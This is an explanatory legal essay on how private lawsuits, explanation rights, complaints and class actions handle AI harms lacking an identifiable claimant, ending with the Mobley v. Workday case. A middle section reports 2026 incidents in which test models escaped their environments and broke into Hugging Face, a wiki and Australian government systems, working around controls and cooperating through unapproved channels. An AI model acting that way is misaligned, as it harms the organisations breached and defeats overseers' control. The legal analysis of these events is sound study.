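# Individual rights, private lawsuits and AI harms with no identifiable claimant

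## What a legal claim needs and which AI harms cannot supply it

Individuals, classes of people or organisations carry out private enforcement of the law by bringing claims in court, while regulators, prosecutors and attorneys general carry out public enforcement. Both apply to artificial intelligence (AI). If a bank's software denies someone credit, or a faulty product injures them, they can complain or sue, and a company that expects such suits has a reason to take care.

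Some of the harms that people fear from AI have no identifiable claimant, meaning a particular person or body that can show a court its own injury from the defendant's conduct. Catastrophic risk, the chance of mass death or of damage too great for any defendant to compensate, has no such claimant because a catastrophe that has not happened has injured nobody. Other harms, such as a slow loss of trust in elections, fall on a society as a whole rather than on any particular member. How much private claims can do about such harms, and whether public enforcement or wider rules on who may sue could address the rest, depends on what a legal claim requires.

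### The parts of a claim

Legal systems differ in the details, but a private claim generally needs four things. First, the claimant must hold a right that the defendant infringed. Second, the claimant must have suffered harm, such as physical injury, property damage or financial loss. Some fields of law also recognize harm to privacy or equal treatment. Third, the harm must be traceable to the defendant. Fourth, the court must be able to grant a remedy, usually damages (money to compensate for a loss) or an injunction (an order to do something or stop doing it).

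The right-holder is the part of a claim that non-lawyers are most likely to overlook, since it seems enough that the defendant behaved badly and harm followed. In 1924, guards on a New York railway platform dislodged a man's package while helping him onto a moving train. The package held fireworks, which exploded, and the shock knocked down some scales at the other end of the platform, which struck a waiting passenger, Helen Palsgraf. New York's highest court rejected her claim by four votes to three. Chief Judge Cardozo wrote in *Palsgraf v. Long Island R.R. Co.* (1928) that a plaintiff must show a wrong to herself, and that conduct that is wrongful only "because unsocial", and wrongs no one in particular, is not enough. The guards may have been careless with the man's property, but they had no reason to think the package endangered a woman standing so far away. Judge Andrews, dissenting,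 thought that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large, but even on his view nobody can sue unless somebody has been hurt.

AI makes a traceable cause harder to show. According to *How to Count AIs*, an article on liability for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), the first question to settle is which AI caused the harm. Agents have no bodies, they can copy, split and merge, and what looks like one agent is often a group running on several models. The difficulty may be smaller than it sounds. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior says that when a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from the circumstances without seeing the car's data. Her point helps a claimant who already has the other parts of a claim, as a person hit by the car would.

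Before a court weighs any of this, it decides whether the claimant has standing, meaning the right to bring the case at all. In US federal courts, standing rests on a constitutional test that Congress can only partly relax. Legislators can also create a private right of action, a provision that lets private parties, not only the government, sue over a breach. Without one, a duty may exist that nobody outside government can enforce. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, found such a duty in North Carolina. The state's framework for responsible AI use directs agencies to notify people whom an AI system may affect, but it expressly creates no enforceable right. A resident who never receives the notice therefore cannot sue over the agency's failure to provide it.

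Both private and public enforcement can act before or after a harm. Damages and most fines come afterwards (ex post), while injunctions, licences and compulsory safety assessments can come beforehand (ex ante). Private claims tend to come afterwards because a claimant usually has no case until she is injured. This is tolerable where the defendant can pay and the claimant can recover, but an order made after irreparable harm is worth very little.

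### Individual, collective and societal harm

In *Beyond the individual* (2021), Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, sorts the harms of AI by whose interests they set back. Following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, she defines harm as the wrongful thwarting of an interest. If the police use a facial recognition system that is biased against people of colour, a man they wrongly stop because of it suffers individual harm. All the people the system disadvantages in this way, who may be strangers to one another, suffer collective harm, which is the sum of their individual harms. But people the cameras never scan, including white people, also have an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Smuha calls damage to that interest societal harm, and on her account adding up individual harms does not produce it.

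Her other examples concern elections and public administration. Firms can profile the users of a service and target them with political messages that exploit their weaknesses, as in the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The users may well have consented to the use of their data, which greatly weakens a data protection claim, yet the integrity of the vote matters just as much to people who don't use the service. In public administration, officials rely on AI to allocate benefits, detect tax fraud or predict reoffending, often without knowing enough to check the output. Someone who receives a wrong decision may have a remedy, but everyone is harmed when officials become less accountable to the law.

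Claims by the people directly affected would sometimes protect the wider interest too, if anybody brought them. Smuha describes three obstacles to bringing them. People often cannot tell that an opaque system has harmed them, let alone prove it (the knowledge gap problem). Those who can tell may find their loss too small to justify the cost of a case (the threshold problem). And some people have agreed to the practice in exchange for a service they like, and do not want to complain (the egocentrism problem). Societal harm also tends to appear late and to build up from many repetitions, often by many actors. Smuha finds this problem of many hands at three levels: among the components of a single system, among the people in the organisation that uses it, and among all the organisations that use similar systems.

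Whether societal harm is a separate kind of harm makes little difference to a lawsuit, because a claimant whose injury is the same as everyone else's has trouble showing that the wrong was a wrong to her. It may not be separate, since individual people hold the interest in living among equals, and one could call the harm collective and count the whole population as the group. Smuha grants that individual rights have occasionally supported claims about a shared interest, as in the Dutch *Urgenda* case of 2019 about greenhouse gas emissions. She thinks this route is unreliable because courts will typically still want proof of individual harm. She prefers the model of environmental law, which puts prevention first and lets members of the public challenge some official decisions without showing any harm to themselves.

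Catastrophic risk does not fit neatly into Smuha's scheme. The societal harms she describes are slow and intangible, whereas an engineered epidemic or an attack on a power grid would be sudden and would cause deaths, injuries and financial losses that the law ordinarily recognises. Before such an event, nobody has yet been harmed. Afterwards, it would be a collective harm with many claimants and no defendant able to pay them. Private claims fail here because of timing and scale, but in Smuha's own cases they fail because the interest belongs to no particular claimant.

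Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) has since described harms that lack a further element, the wrong itself. Its report *Collective Societal Risks* (2026) builds on Smuha and deals with effects that arise from many design decisions, each of them lawful. It distinguishes informational risks to the supply of reliable knowledge, cognitive risks to how people interpret and judge what they read, and behavioural risks from steering users' choices. In an accompanying interview, the report's author, Heidi Lund, names recommendation, ranking and nudging as typical sources. She explains that EU rules focus on individual harm, an identifiable incident and clear causality, while these effects develop gradually across a population. A user who wanted to sue over them would have to identify a rule that somebody broke, and there might not be one.

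The Board's evidence for the size of such effects is weaker than its legal argument. It concedes that there is still little systematic measurement of their impact on trade, its main concern. It proposes no new legislation and asks instead for better enforcement of existing law. But it points out that medicines, food additives and financial products are assessed before sale, and that this has not ended innovation in those industries.

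One EU law already recognises the shared interest. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, defines the "systemic risk" of the most capable general-purpose models to include foreseeable negative effects on society as a whole. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) used that definition to sort 86 academic works and arrived at 13 categories of risk, including loss of control, warfare, democracy and the economy. They conclude that such risks rarely have a single source and tend to be cumulative. They also describe political messages that tip an election although no message violates anyone's rights. A regulator may be able to act on such a definition, but it does not give individual citizens a legal claim.

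### Four situations that look alike

The phrase AI harms "without victims" covers at least four different situations, which people often treat as one. These situations lack different parts of a legal claim.

| Situation | Right-holder | Injury | Traceable cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims who do not know | Yes | Yes | Yes, but hidden | Yes, once they find out |
| Victims certain in number, unknown by name | Yes, but nobody can pick them out | Yes | Not for any one person | Damages, if the court accepts a probability |
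| A risk to everyone that may never materialise | Nobody in particular | None yet | Often clear | An order beforehand; nothing adequate afterwards |
| Victims not yet born | None yet | None yet | Uncertain over decades | An order now, if someone may ask for it |

Victims who do not know they have been wronged still have a complete claim in law. One example is a job applicant whom a screening program rejects before any human reads her letter. Organisations can be in the same position. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the production systems of three outside organisations during security tests. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, note that two of the three had not detected the intrusion. These victims need information, and a duty to notify them would mostly meet that need.

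Information about the system does not help when the number of victims is certain but their names are unknown. Suppose a health service uses a diagnostic program on a million patients, and the program misses 1,000 cancers that doctors would also have missed and 200 that they would have caught. Each of the 1,200 patients can show only a one-in-six chance (200 out of 1,200) that the program caused her missed diagnosis. Civil courts ordinarily require a probability above one half, so all 1,200 would lose. If the program had missed 1,100 extra cancers instead of 200, each patient's probability would be 1,100 out of 2,100, or 52 per cent, and all of them could win on the same evidence, including the 1,000 it did not harm. Some courts soften this rule by awarding damages for a lost chance. Suing before the harm occurs is even harder, because no patient can say that she will be among the 200.

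When everyone shares a risk, the defendant and its conduct may be well known. Suppose that a model carries a one-in-100,000 chance of setting off a disaster that kills all eight billion people. The expected toll is 80,000 deaths, but each person's own risk is small and no different from her neighbour's. A court could in principle order the developer to stop, but it lacks a claimant with an injury of her own. The legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that because organisations that build AI do not bear the cost of diffuse harms to society, they have limited incentive to install adequate safeguards.

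People not yet born cannot instruct a lawyer or receive damages. Their injury is also hard to state. Large changes in a society affect who meets whom, and therefore who is born, so a person born in 2060 may owe her life to the events she would complain of. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem and dispute how much weight it deserves. Future people also cannot vote or protest about a risk, as people who share one today can, so they depend on someone else to speak for them.

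### A refused loan and a near miss

If a bank's scoring system refuses a woman a loan because of her ethnic origin, she has every element of a legal claim, though she may struggle to prove her case. Discrimination law gives her a right, she has lost the loan or must borrow on worse terms, the bank made the decision, and a court can award damages or order the bank to decide again.

A series of incidents in 2026 shows the opposite pattern, in which there is an injured party but no identifiable defendant. In July, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped the closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Cohen and colleagues report that the models took roughly 17,000 actions in under two days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials,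 but no evidence of tampering with its public models. The company published the disclosure on 16 July and, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, did not know who was responsible until OpenAI came forward, which left it without a defendant for five days.

Other cases emerged over the following months. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki, and LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* mentions that they had leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users. In June the agents had broken into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that the agents did not reach individuals' medical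 records and that the government learned of the breach almost three months late. On 2 October, ABC News published *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026).

The organisations that were attacked may have claims. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, allows anyone who suffers "damage or loss" from a violation to sue. Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that a company is reckless if it disables safeguards and leaves a capable model connected to outside networks, though no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion. The law professor Gabriel Weil says in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had done the same thing, but that for now the law treats an AI agent very differently. Other scholars quoted by eNCA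 see more promise in a civil claim for negligence. One of them, Ryan Calo, says the next claimant will find it easier to show that the developer could have foreseen the danger.

Even a plaintiff who won completely would recover little. Hugging Face could recover the costs of investigating the intrusion, making repairs and replacing credentials. The volunteers behind a wiki might not reach the $5,000 of loss that the Act requires in most civil cases. Victims also don't have to sue. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said that his company would take no legal action for the time being, and that lawmakers should think about the legal framework for this kind of risk. He could let the matter drop because the claim belonged only to his company.

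OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" for the world, showing that without proper safeguards, highly capable agents can now work around technical controls, cooperate through channels nobody approved and take dangerous actions that no human directed. This is a near miss, an incident that does little damage but reveals that a much larger harm was possible. A hospital or a power company faced the same danger as Hugging Face, but neither has a claim for an attack that did not happen. Most of those who have since taken legal steps are not the organisations that the agents entered. More than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents, Axios reported, and in November four advocacy groups cited the incidents in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition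 Law*.

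## Rights to an explanation and to contest a decision

Someone refused a loan cannot contest the decision until she knows that software made it, and roughly why. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives her rights to find out and to object, and the AI Act adds a right to an explanation. Since the 1970s, lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit. These rights all apply to decisions about a particular person, so they are much better suited to a refused loan than to a dangerous model.

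### From a refusal to a correction

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes the article as a general ban with exceptions. For example, a company may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract or if the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the person has the right to have a human review the decision, to give their side and to contest the result.

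A company that takes such decisions must tell people that it does. A person can use Article 15 to request the data the company holds about her and "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the decision. The company normally has a month to reply. She can then contest the decision or require the company to correct wrong data. If it refuses, she can complain to a data protection authority or go to court.

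How useful a right to an explanation is depends on what counts as a decision and what counts as an explanation, and the EU Court of Justice has ruled on both in cases about credit scores. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and would not say which data it had used or how it had weighted them. It also argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score, and the lender could not have explained it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

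*Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated credit assessment had rated her too low. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither the formula alone nor an exhaustive description of every step would meet that requirement. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result. If a company believes that the answer contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

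American credit law requires less of an explanation, but it requires lenders to notify refused applicants whether or not those applicants suspect a problem. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of a refusal. It must give the specific main reasons or tell her that she may request them, and it cannot say only that her score was too low. These rules apply whether a person or a program made the decision. If the refusal was based on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets her obtain the report and dispute errors in it. Neither statute requires the lender to reconsider her application once it has given an honest reason.

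The EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which a human takes part. Annex III of the Act lists "high-risk" systems in areas such as hiring, education and credit. Article 26(11) requires organisations that use these systems to tell people that the systems are making or assisting decisions about them. Under Article 86, a person who considers that such a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can demand an explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 doesn't give her a right to have the decision changed, so she needs another law for that.

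### What the Digital Omnibus has changed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying both laws in the Digital Omnibus. By December 2026 only the part on the AI Act had become law, entering into force on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley. Heuking's *AI Omnibus 2026* (2026) explains that the EU postponed the obligations for Annex III systems because the technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. According to Digital Policy Alert, the agreement also set a fixed date for the duty to notify people under Article 26(11). Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act and may formally apply already, but until the postponed duties take effect, a company may lack the documentation needed to give a good explanation.

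The part on the GDPR is still a proposal. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the Commission's text would stop treating Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions, and would let companies refuse some access requests or charge for them. The member states have resisted part of this. A compromise text from April, explained in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), kept the prohibition, but it helps companies by clarifying that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it instead.

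The member states settled their negotiating position in October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). In *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, White notes that talks on a final text must wait for the European Parliament to reach its own position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, says this should happen in February. For now, Articles 15 and 22 apply as before.

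### A training run decides nothing about anyone

Suppose a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) trains a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, and uses it only internally. Millions of people might have reason to worry, but the company has not accepted, refused or scored any of them.

*SCHUFA* does not help them. The Court attributed the decision to the agency that supplied the score rather than to the lender. Even if a later court attributed it to the developer of the scoring software, the score would still be a statement about one person. During training, however, a developer adjusts the model's internal settings over an enormous quantity of text and other data, and need not reach a conclusion about anybody.

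Without a decision, the developer has nobody to notify. A member of the public can still send it a request, because most of Article 15 applies whenever a company handles someone's personal data. If her old blog posts are in the training set, she may be entitled to know and may be able to object. Rudl reports that the member states want to preserve a right to object where companies rely on "legitimate interest" to train on personal data. No other individual right comes closer to restricting a training run, but this one covers her data rather than whether the model is trained. If her objection succeeds, the company may have to stop using her posts, but it can continue training the model without them.

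It is also unclear what an explanation would explain. In *Dun and Bradstreet*, the Court suggested explaining how different data about the woman would have changed her result, but here there is no result to compare. Judging whether the model is dangerous requires knowing what it can do for anyone who obtains it and how well the company guards it. Finding that out takes many tests of the model and an inspection of the company's security, and even a good account of one output would not be enough. There would also be no refusal to reverse, and correcting a mistaken entry about one person would not reduce the danger.

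A developer can use a model to make decisions about people even if it never releases the model. If it uses the model to reject job applicants, for example, they can ask why, and *SCHUFA* may help them even if a manager signs the rejection letters after barely reading them. The explanation will concern their applications, so even a perfect one would not show whether the model can help people build weapons.

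Annex III of the AI Act classes systems that help run electricity, water and other critical infrastructure as high-risk. These are the listed systems closest to large-scale disasters, but Article 86 expressly excludes them from the right to an explanation. The exception makes sense because the right applies to decisions about individuals. If a faulty control system cuts off a city's power, the residents all suffer from the same event, and nobody has made a separate decision about each of them.

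### Complaints that need no decision

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act may complain to the authority that supervises AI systems on the market. *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* (Pi and Proctor, 2025) describes this as a right for people when an AI system has infringed their own rights under the Act, but the article's wording is broader. An engineer could complain about her employer's product, and a consumer group could complain about a system that has not yet affected anyone.

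The article therefore removes the need for an identifiable claimant, but it gives the complainant very few rights. The authority must take the complaint into account and deal with it under its own procedures. The complainant cannot make it open an investigation, show her the evidence or order the company to stop, and she receives no compensation. Someone who complains under the GDPR is better off, since she can take the data protection authority to court if it has told her nothing after three months. Article 99(10) of the AI Act, on judicial remedies, deals with how authorities use their power to impose penalties, so it mainly protects the companies that face them, although Pi and Proctor also count it among the improvements for individuals.

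A complaint may still lead to an investigation. The amended Act, in a marked-up version from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), allows the AI Office, a body within the European Commission, to act on an Article 85 complaint or on its own initiative. The Office can demand access to a system, inspect premises and order a company to preserve documents. If the company resists, the Office can impose penalty payments for each day of delay, up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover.

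The Office decides whether to use these powers. When a member state's contact point asks it to take a case, the Office has four months to say whether it will, and must give reasons if it refuses. The text sets no such deadline for answering a complainant. Unlike the complainant, the company under investigation has a right to defend itself and to see much of the file. The complainant might be able to read the outcome, because the Office must publish its decisions on infringements, with the names of the parties.

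These powers cover AI systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, while the Office supervises the models themselves under separate rules. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before the company puts it on the market or into service. An Article 85 complaint about a training run for a model that the company never releases could therefore be accurate and still not describe a breach of the Act.

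### When enforcement waits for complaints

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, has tested how well complaints work when many people could make them. The law covers software that employers use to screen candidates for jobs and promotions. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, employers' main duties are to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates that they use such a tool. Violations carry civil penalties. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and has relied largely on complaints to find violations.

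Wright, Muenster and colleagues examined the first months of the law in *Null Compliance* (2024). They had 155 students act as prospective applicants and look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found bias audits from 18 employers (about 5 per cent) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3 per cent).

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no audit on its website may be violating the law, may use no such software, or may have concluded that its software does not count. Outsiders cannot tell which, and the study calls this "null compliance". The results of the published audits were also suspiciously good. The audits compare each group's selection rate with that of the group selected most often,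 and nearly all reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in US discrimination cases. Employers with worse results may have chosen not to publish them.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, then examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The department received two complaints about hiring software in that period. The auditors placed test calls to the city's general helpline, and three-quarters of them never reached the right department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one problem. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). In their report, published in December 2025, the auditors called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk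 for employers* (2026). DCI Consulting writes that the city has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

The 17 potential violations make it hard to believe that there were only two complaints because employers were behaving well, even if some of the violations turn out to be harmless. It is more likely that applicants did not know AI had screened them. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), this is often the case when employers do not disclose their use of AI. The notice is supposed to start the process, but the employer who has to send it is also the one who would suffer from a complaint. The knowledge gap that Smuha describes extends well beyond hiring. In *Regulating Algorithmic Harms*, Lu (2025) points out that millions of social media users noticed nothing until whistleblowers spoke out.

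Organised claimants can do much better than this. Turki (2026) notes in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* that Uber drivers have used GDPR access requests to defend their rights at work. In 2023 a Dutch appeal court ruled largely in favour of drivers who wanted to know how the company's software managed them. These drivers knew each other, had a union's support and could see that something had happened to their accounts. New York could probably also get more complaints by making employers justify any claim that the law does not apply to them and by handling telephone calls properly.

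None of those repairs would produce someone to complain about a model inside a laboratory. Better notices help in hiring because each one goes to someone who applied for a job and wants it. When everyone shares a risk, there is no list of people to notify, and few of those who heard about it would have the evidence to complain. A regulator that waited for complaints would hear nothing, and could not conclude from this that the model was safe. It would have to inspect without being asked, or rely on employees and researchers willing to report what they know.

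### Could duties to explain make models safer anyway?

Individual rights arguably improve systems even for people who never use them. A lender that may have to justify any refusal needs to record the data it used, the model version and the result. US credit rules require lenders to keep most application records for 25 months. The lender also has to know which factors drive its model. To answer in the way the Court suggested in *Dun and Bradstreet*, it must be able to rerun the case with different data. A company that cannot do this has a reason to study its model more closely or choose a simpler one. Once the records and tests exist, engineers can use them to find faults, and a regulator can ask to see them.

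A right to an explanation could also put pressure on the developers of general-purpose models. A bank that uses such a model for lending has to be able to explain the model's decisions, and may refuse to buy one whose developer cannot help. Methods for tracing why a model rejected a loan application might later help researchers find out why a model behaved deceptively in testing.

This is plausible for records but much less so for dangerous abilities. A bank needs to know why its model treats two applicants differently, but has no reason to test whether the same model can hack into a power station. It can also limit its duty to explain by using a small, old-fashioned scoring model for loans, which would reveal nothing about frontier models. And an explanation that satisfies a customer may not describe the model very well, because the bank can calculate how changes in the data affect the answer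 without understanding how the model produces it.

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale raised a more general objection in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017). They warn of a "transparency fallacy": most people lack the time and expertise to use an explanation, just as most people click through privacy notices without reading them. An explanation of one decision may also fail to reveal discrimination that is visible only across many. They place more hope in duties that apply while a company designs its system, such as impact assessments and certification, which do not depend on a customer complaining.

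Margot Kaminski argues in *Binary Governance* (2019) for combining individual rights with regulation of the system. She thinks that people are owed reasons as a matter of dignity and need to be able to check whether the grounds for a decision were legitimate, and that regulating the system cannot give them this. But correcting errors and bias throughout a system takes continuing oversight of the company, and she warns that this oversight will fail if it involves only regulators and companies, with no outsiders able to see in. Individual rights help outsiders see in, so on her account the two approaches support each other. Lu similarly proposes combining individual rights with impact assessments and disclosure duties, although she expressly leaves existential risk aside.

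Kaminski seems to be right about loans and jobs, since New York's experience shows how badly regulation of the system can work when applicants are not informed. Of her two approaches, only oversight of the company can be applied to a training run. Article 35 of the GDPR already requires a company to assess high-risk uses of personal data before it begins, whether or not anyone has asked. That could cover a training run, but the company carries out the assessment itself and generally does not have to publish it.

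## Discrimination claims and class actions

Counting the results for many applicants may reveal discrimination that an explanation of one decision does not. US employment law lets plaintiffs use such counts as evidence, and a class action (one lawsuit on behalf of many people with similar claims) lets plaintiffs share the cost of obtaining that evidence. Few other private claims address harm to large groups so directly.

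### Proving harm by comparing groups

A hiring rule that looks neutral has a disparate impact if it disadvantages a protected group, such as women or Black applicants, without sufficient justification, even if the employer did not intend this. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma and certain test scores for jobs that people without them could do well. The requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones.

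The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) lists three things a plaintiff must do: show a significant disparity, identify the practice she objects to, and show that the practice caused the disparity. Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, lets her challenge a selection process as a whole if its parts cannot be separated, which helps when the process is an opaque program.

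If a screening program passes 100 of 200 white applicants and 60 of 200 Black applicants, the pass rates are 50 and 30 per cent, a ratio of 0.6. Under a guideline that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Courts also consider whether chance could explain the gap. If the program treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap this wide less than once in 10,000 times. If 10 of 20 white applicants and 6 of 20 Black applicants passed, the ratio would still be 0.6, but chance would produce such a gap about one time in four.

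The employer can then try to justify the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. Even if it succeeds, the plaintiff can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. Age claims are easier to defend against, since the employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

If Black applicants had passed at the same rate as white ones, 100 of them would have got through instead of 60. The group lost about 40 places because of the program, but nobody can say which of the 140 rejected applicants would have got them. Each has a 2 in 7 chance of being one of them, which is too low for an ordinary civil claim, as in the example of the missed cancers. Plaintiffs can recover more easily under discrimination law. Once they prove discrimination against the group, courts have often made the employer prove that a particular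 applicant would have failed anyway, and some have estimated the group's total lost pay and divided it among the members. Title VII does not allow punitive damages for disparate impact, so the usual remedies are back pay and an order to change the practice.

These claims depend on a comparison between groups. If a system exposes everyone to the same risk of serious injury, the ratio between groups is 1 and there is no disparate-impact claim, whether the risk is 1 per cent or 50 per cent. A real catastrophe would probably affect some groups more than others, as an epidemic might kill more of the old than the young, but the discrimination statutes apply to areas such as jobs, housing and credit, not to danger in general. Even if they did apply, a developer could remove the disparity without making anyone safer, by exposing the young to as much danger as the old.

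Enforcement now depends more on private plaintiffs. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that President Trump signed an executive order in April 2025 directing the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws. An executive order cannot amend those laws, so applicants can still sue.

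### When many people can sue as one

A federal judge must certify a class before anyone can litigate on its behalf. Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires that the class be too large for its members to join the suit individually, and that the members share a question of law or fact. The named plaintiffs' claims must be typical of the class, and those plaintiffs and their lawyers must represent the whole class fairly.

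The question that class members share must have the same answer for all of them. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), about 1.5 million women alleged discrimination in pay and promotion. The Supreme Court refused to let them sue as a class because thousands of local managers had made the decisions, possibly for different reasons. The Court contrasted their case with one in which an employer gives every applicant the same biased test, an example it quoted from its own opinion in *General Telephone Co. v. Falcon* (1982). *Falcon* also illustrates the rule that the claims of whoever represents a class must be typical of the class. A man whose employer had passed him over for promotion could not represent people whom the same company had declined to hire, because he had not suffered the same wrong.

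AI can make certification easier or harder. When a single program replaces many hiring managers, the applicants are like people who all took the same test, and so are tenants whose landlords set rents with one pricing tool. But AI also lets companies treat each customer differently. A false statement on a web page is the same for every visitor, while a chatbot may have misled one customer and told the next one the truth. A judge might have to examine thousands of conversations to find out who has a claim.

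Legislators can make class actions easier or harder through the liability rules they choose. If the developer of a program is liable as well as the businesses that use it, the people it harms in different places can all base their claims on the same conduct. A law can also penalise the use of a forbidden system without requiring each person to prove what would have happened otherwise. But under these rules a developer may end up paying for its customers' mistakes, or a business that uses the system may pay for harm that never occurred.

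The rules for a class action depend on whether the class wants damages or an injunction. A class that wants damages must show that its common questions outweigh the individual ones and that a class action is better than separate suits. Its members must receive notice and may opt out. A class that wants an injunction only has to show that the defendant treated the whole class in a way that one order could correct, and the judge need not let members opt out. In *Dukes*, all nine justices agreed that the women could not use the easier injunction rules to claim individual back pay.

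Under the rule on injunctions, one order would protect the whole class from a danger that everyone shares, but the person who asks for the order still needs standing of her own.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading test of how these rules apply to AI is a case against Workday, whose software employers use to receive and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued in 2023 for race, age and disability discrimination. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 onwards and never got one.

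Workday argued that employers make the hiring decisions. Judge Rita Lin's 2024 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* nevertheless allowed the main claims to continue. Lin reasoned that employers had allegedly delegated part of their traditional role to Workday, whose software recommended some applicants and rejected others. Her reasoning makes a large class more practical, because applicants to many employers can sue one supplier.

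In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 or over. Federal age claims use a "collective action", which people have to opt into, whereas members of a damages class are included unless they opt out. At this early stage Mobley only had to make substantial allegations that the applicants were in a similar position. Workday objected that they had different qualifications, had applied for different jobs and could number in the hundreds of millions. Lin thought they were alike in the way that mattered, because they had allegedly had to compete "on unequal footing". She also held that the size of the group did not justify denying them notice of the case.

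Workday then argued that the age law's disparate-impact provision protects only existing employees, but Lin rejected this in March 2026. HR Dive reports that Workday relied on Congress's failed attempts to amend the law to cover applicants, and that Lin noted the Supreme Court had rejected similar arguments. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a ruling reported on 6 July denied Workday permission to appeal the point immediately.

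Two weeks earlier, on 22 June, Lin had ruled on the latest version of the complaint. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters in the state. She also allowed one plaintiff to argue that the software infers poor health from signs such as an employment gap for medical leave. She struck out another plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

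The plaintiffs have since asked her to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments:

- For the overwhelming majority of those who joined, there is no evidence that its AI features scored or ranked them at all.
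- Two different companies built the three features at issue, and each employer decides whether to switch them on.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.
- Applicants reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers that used a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that did not.

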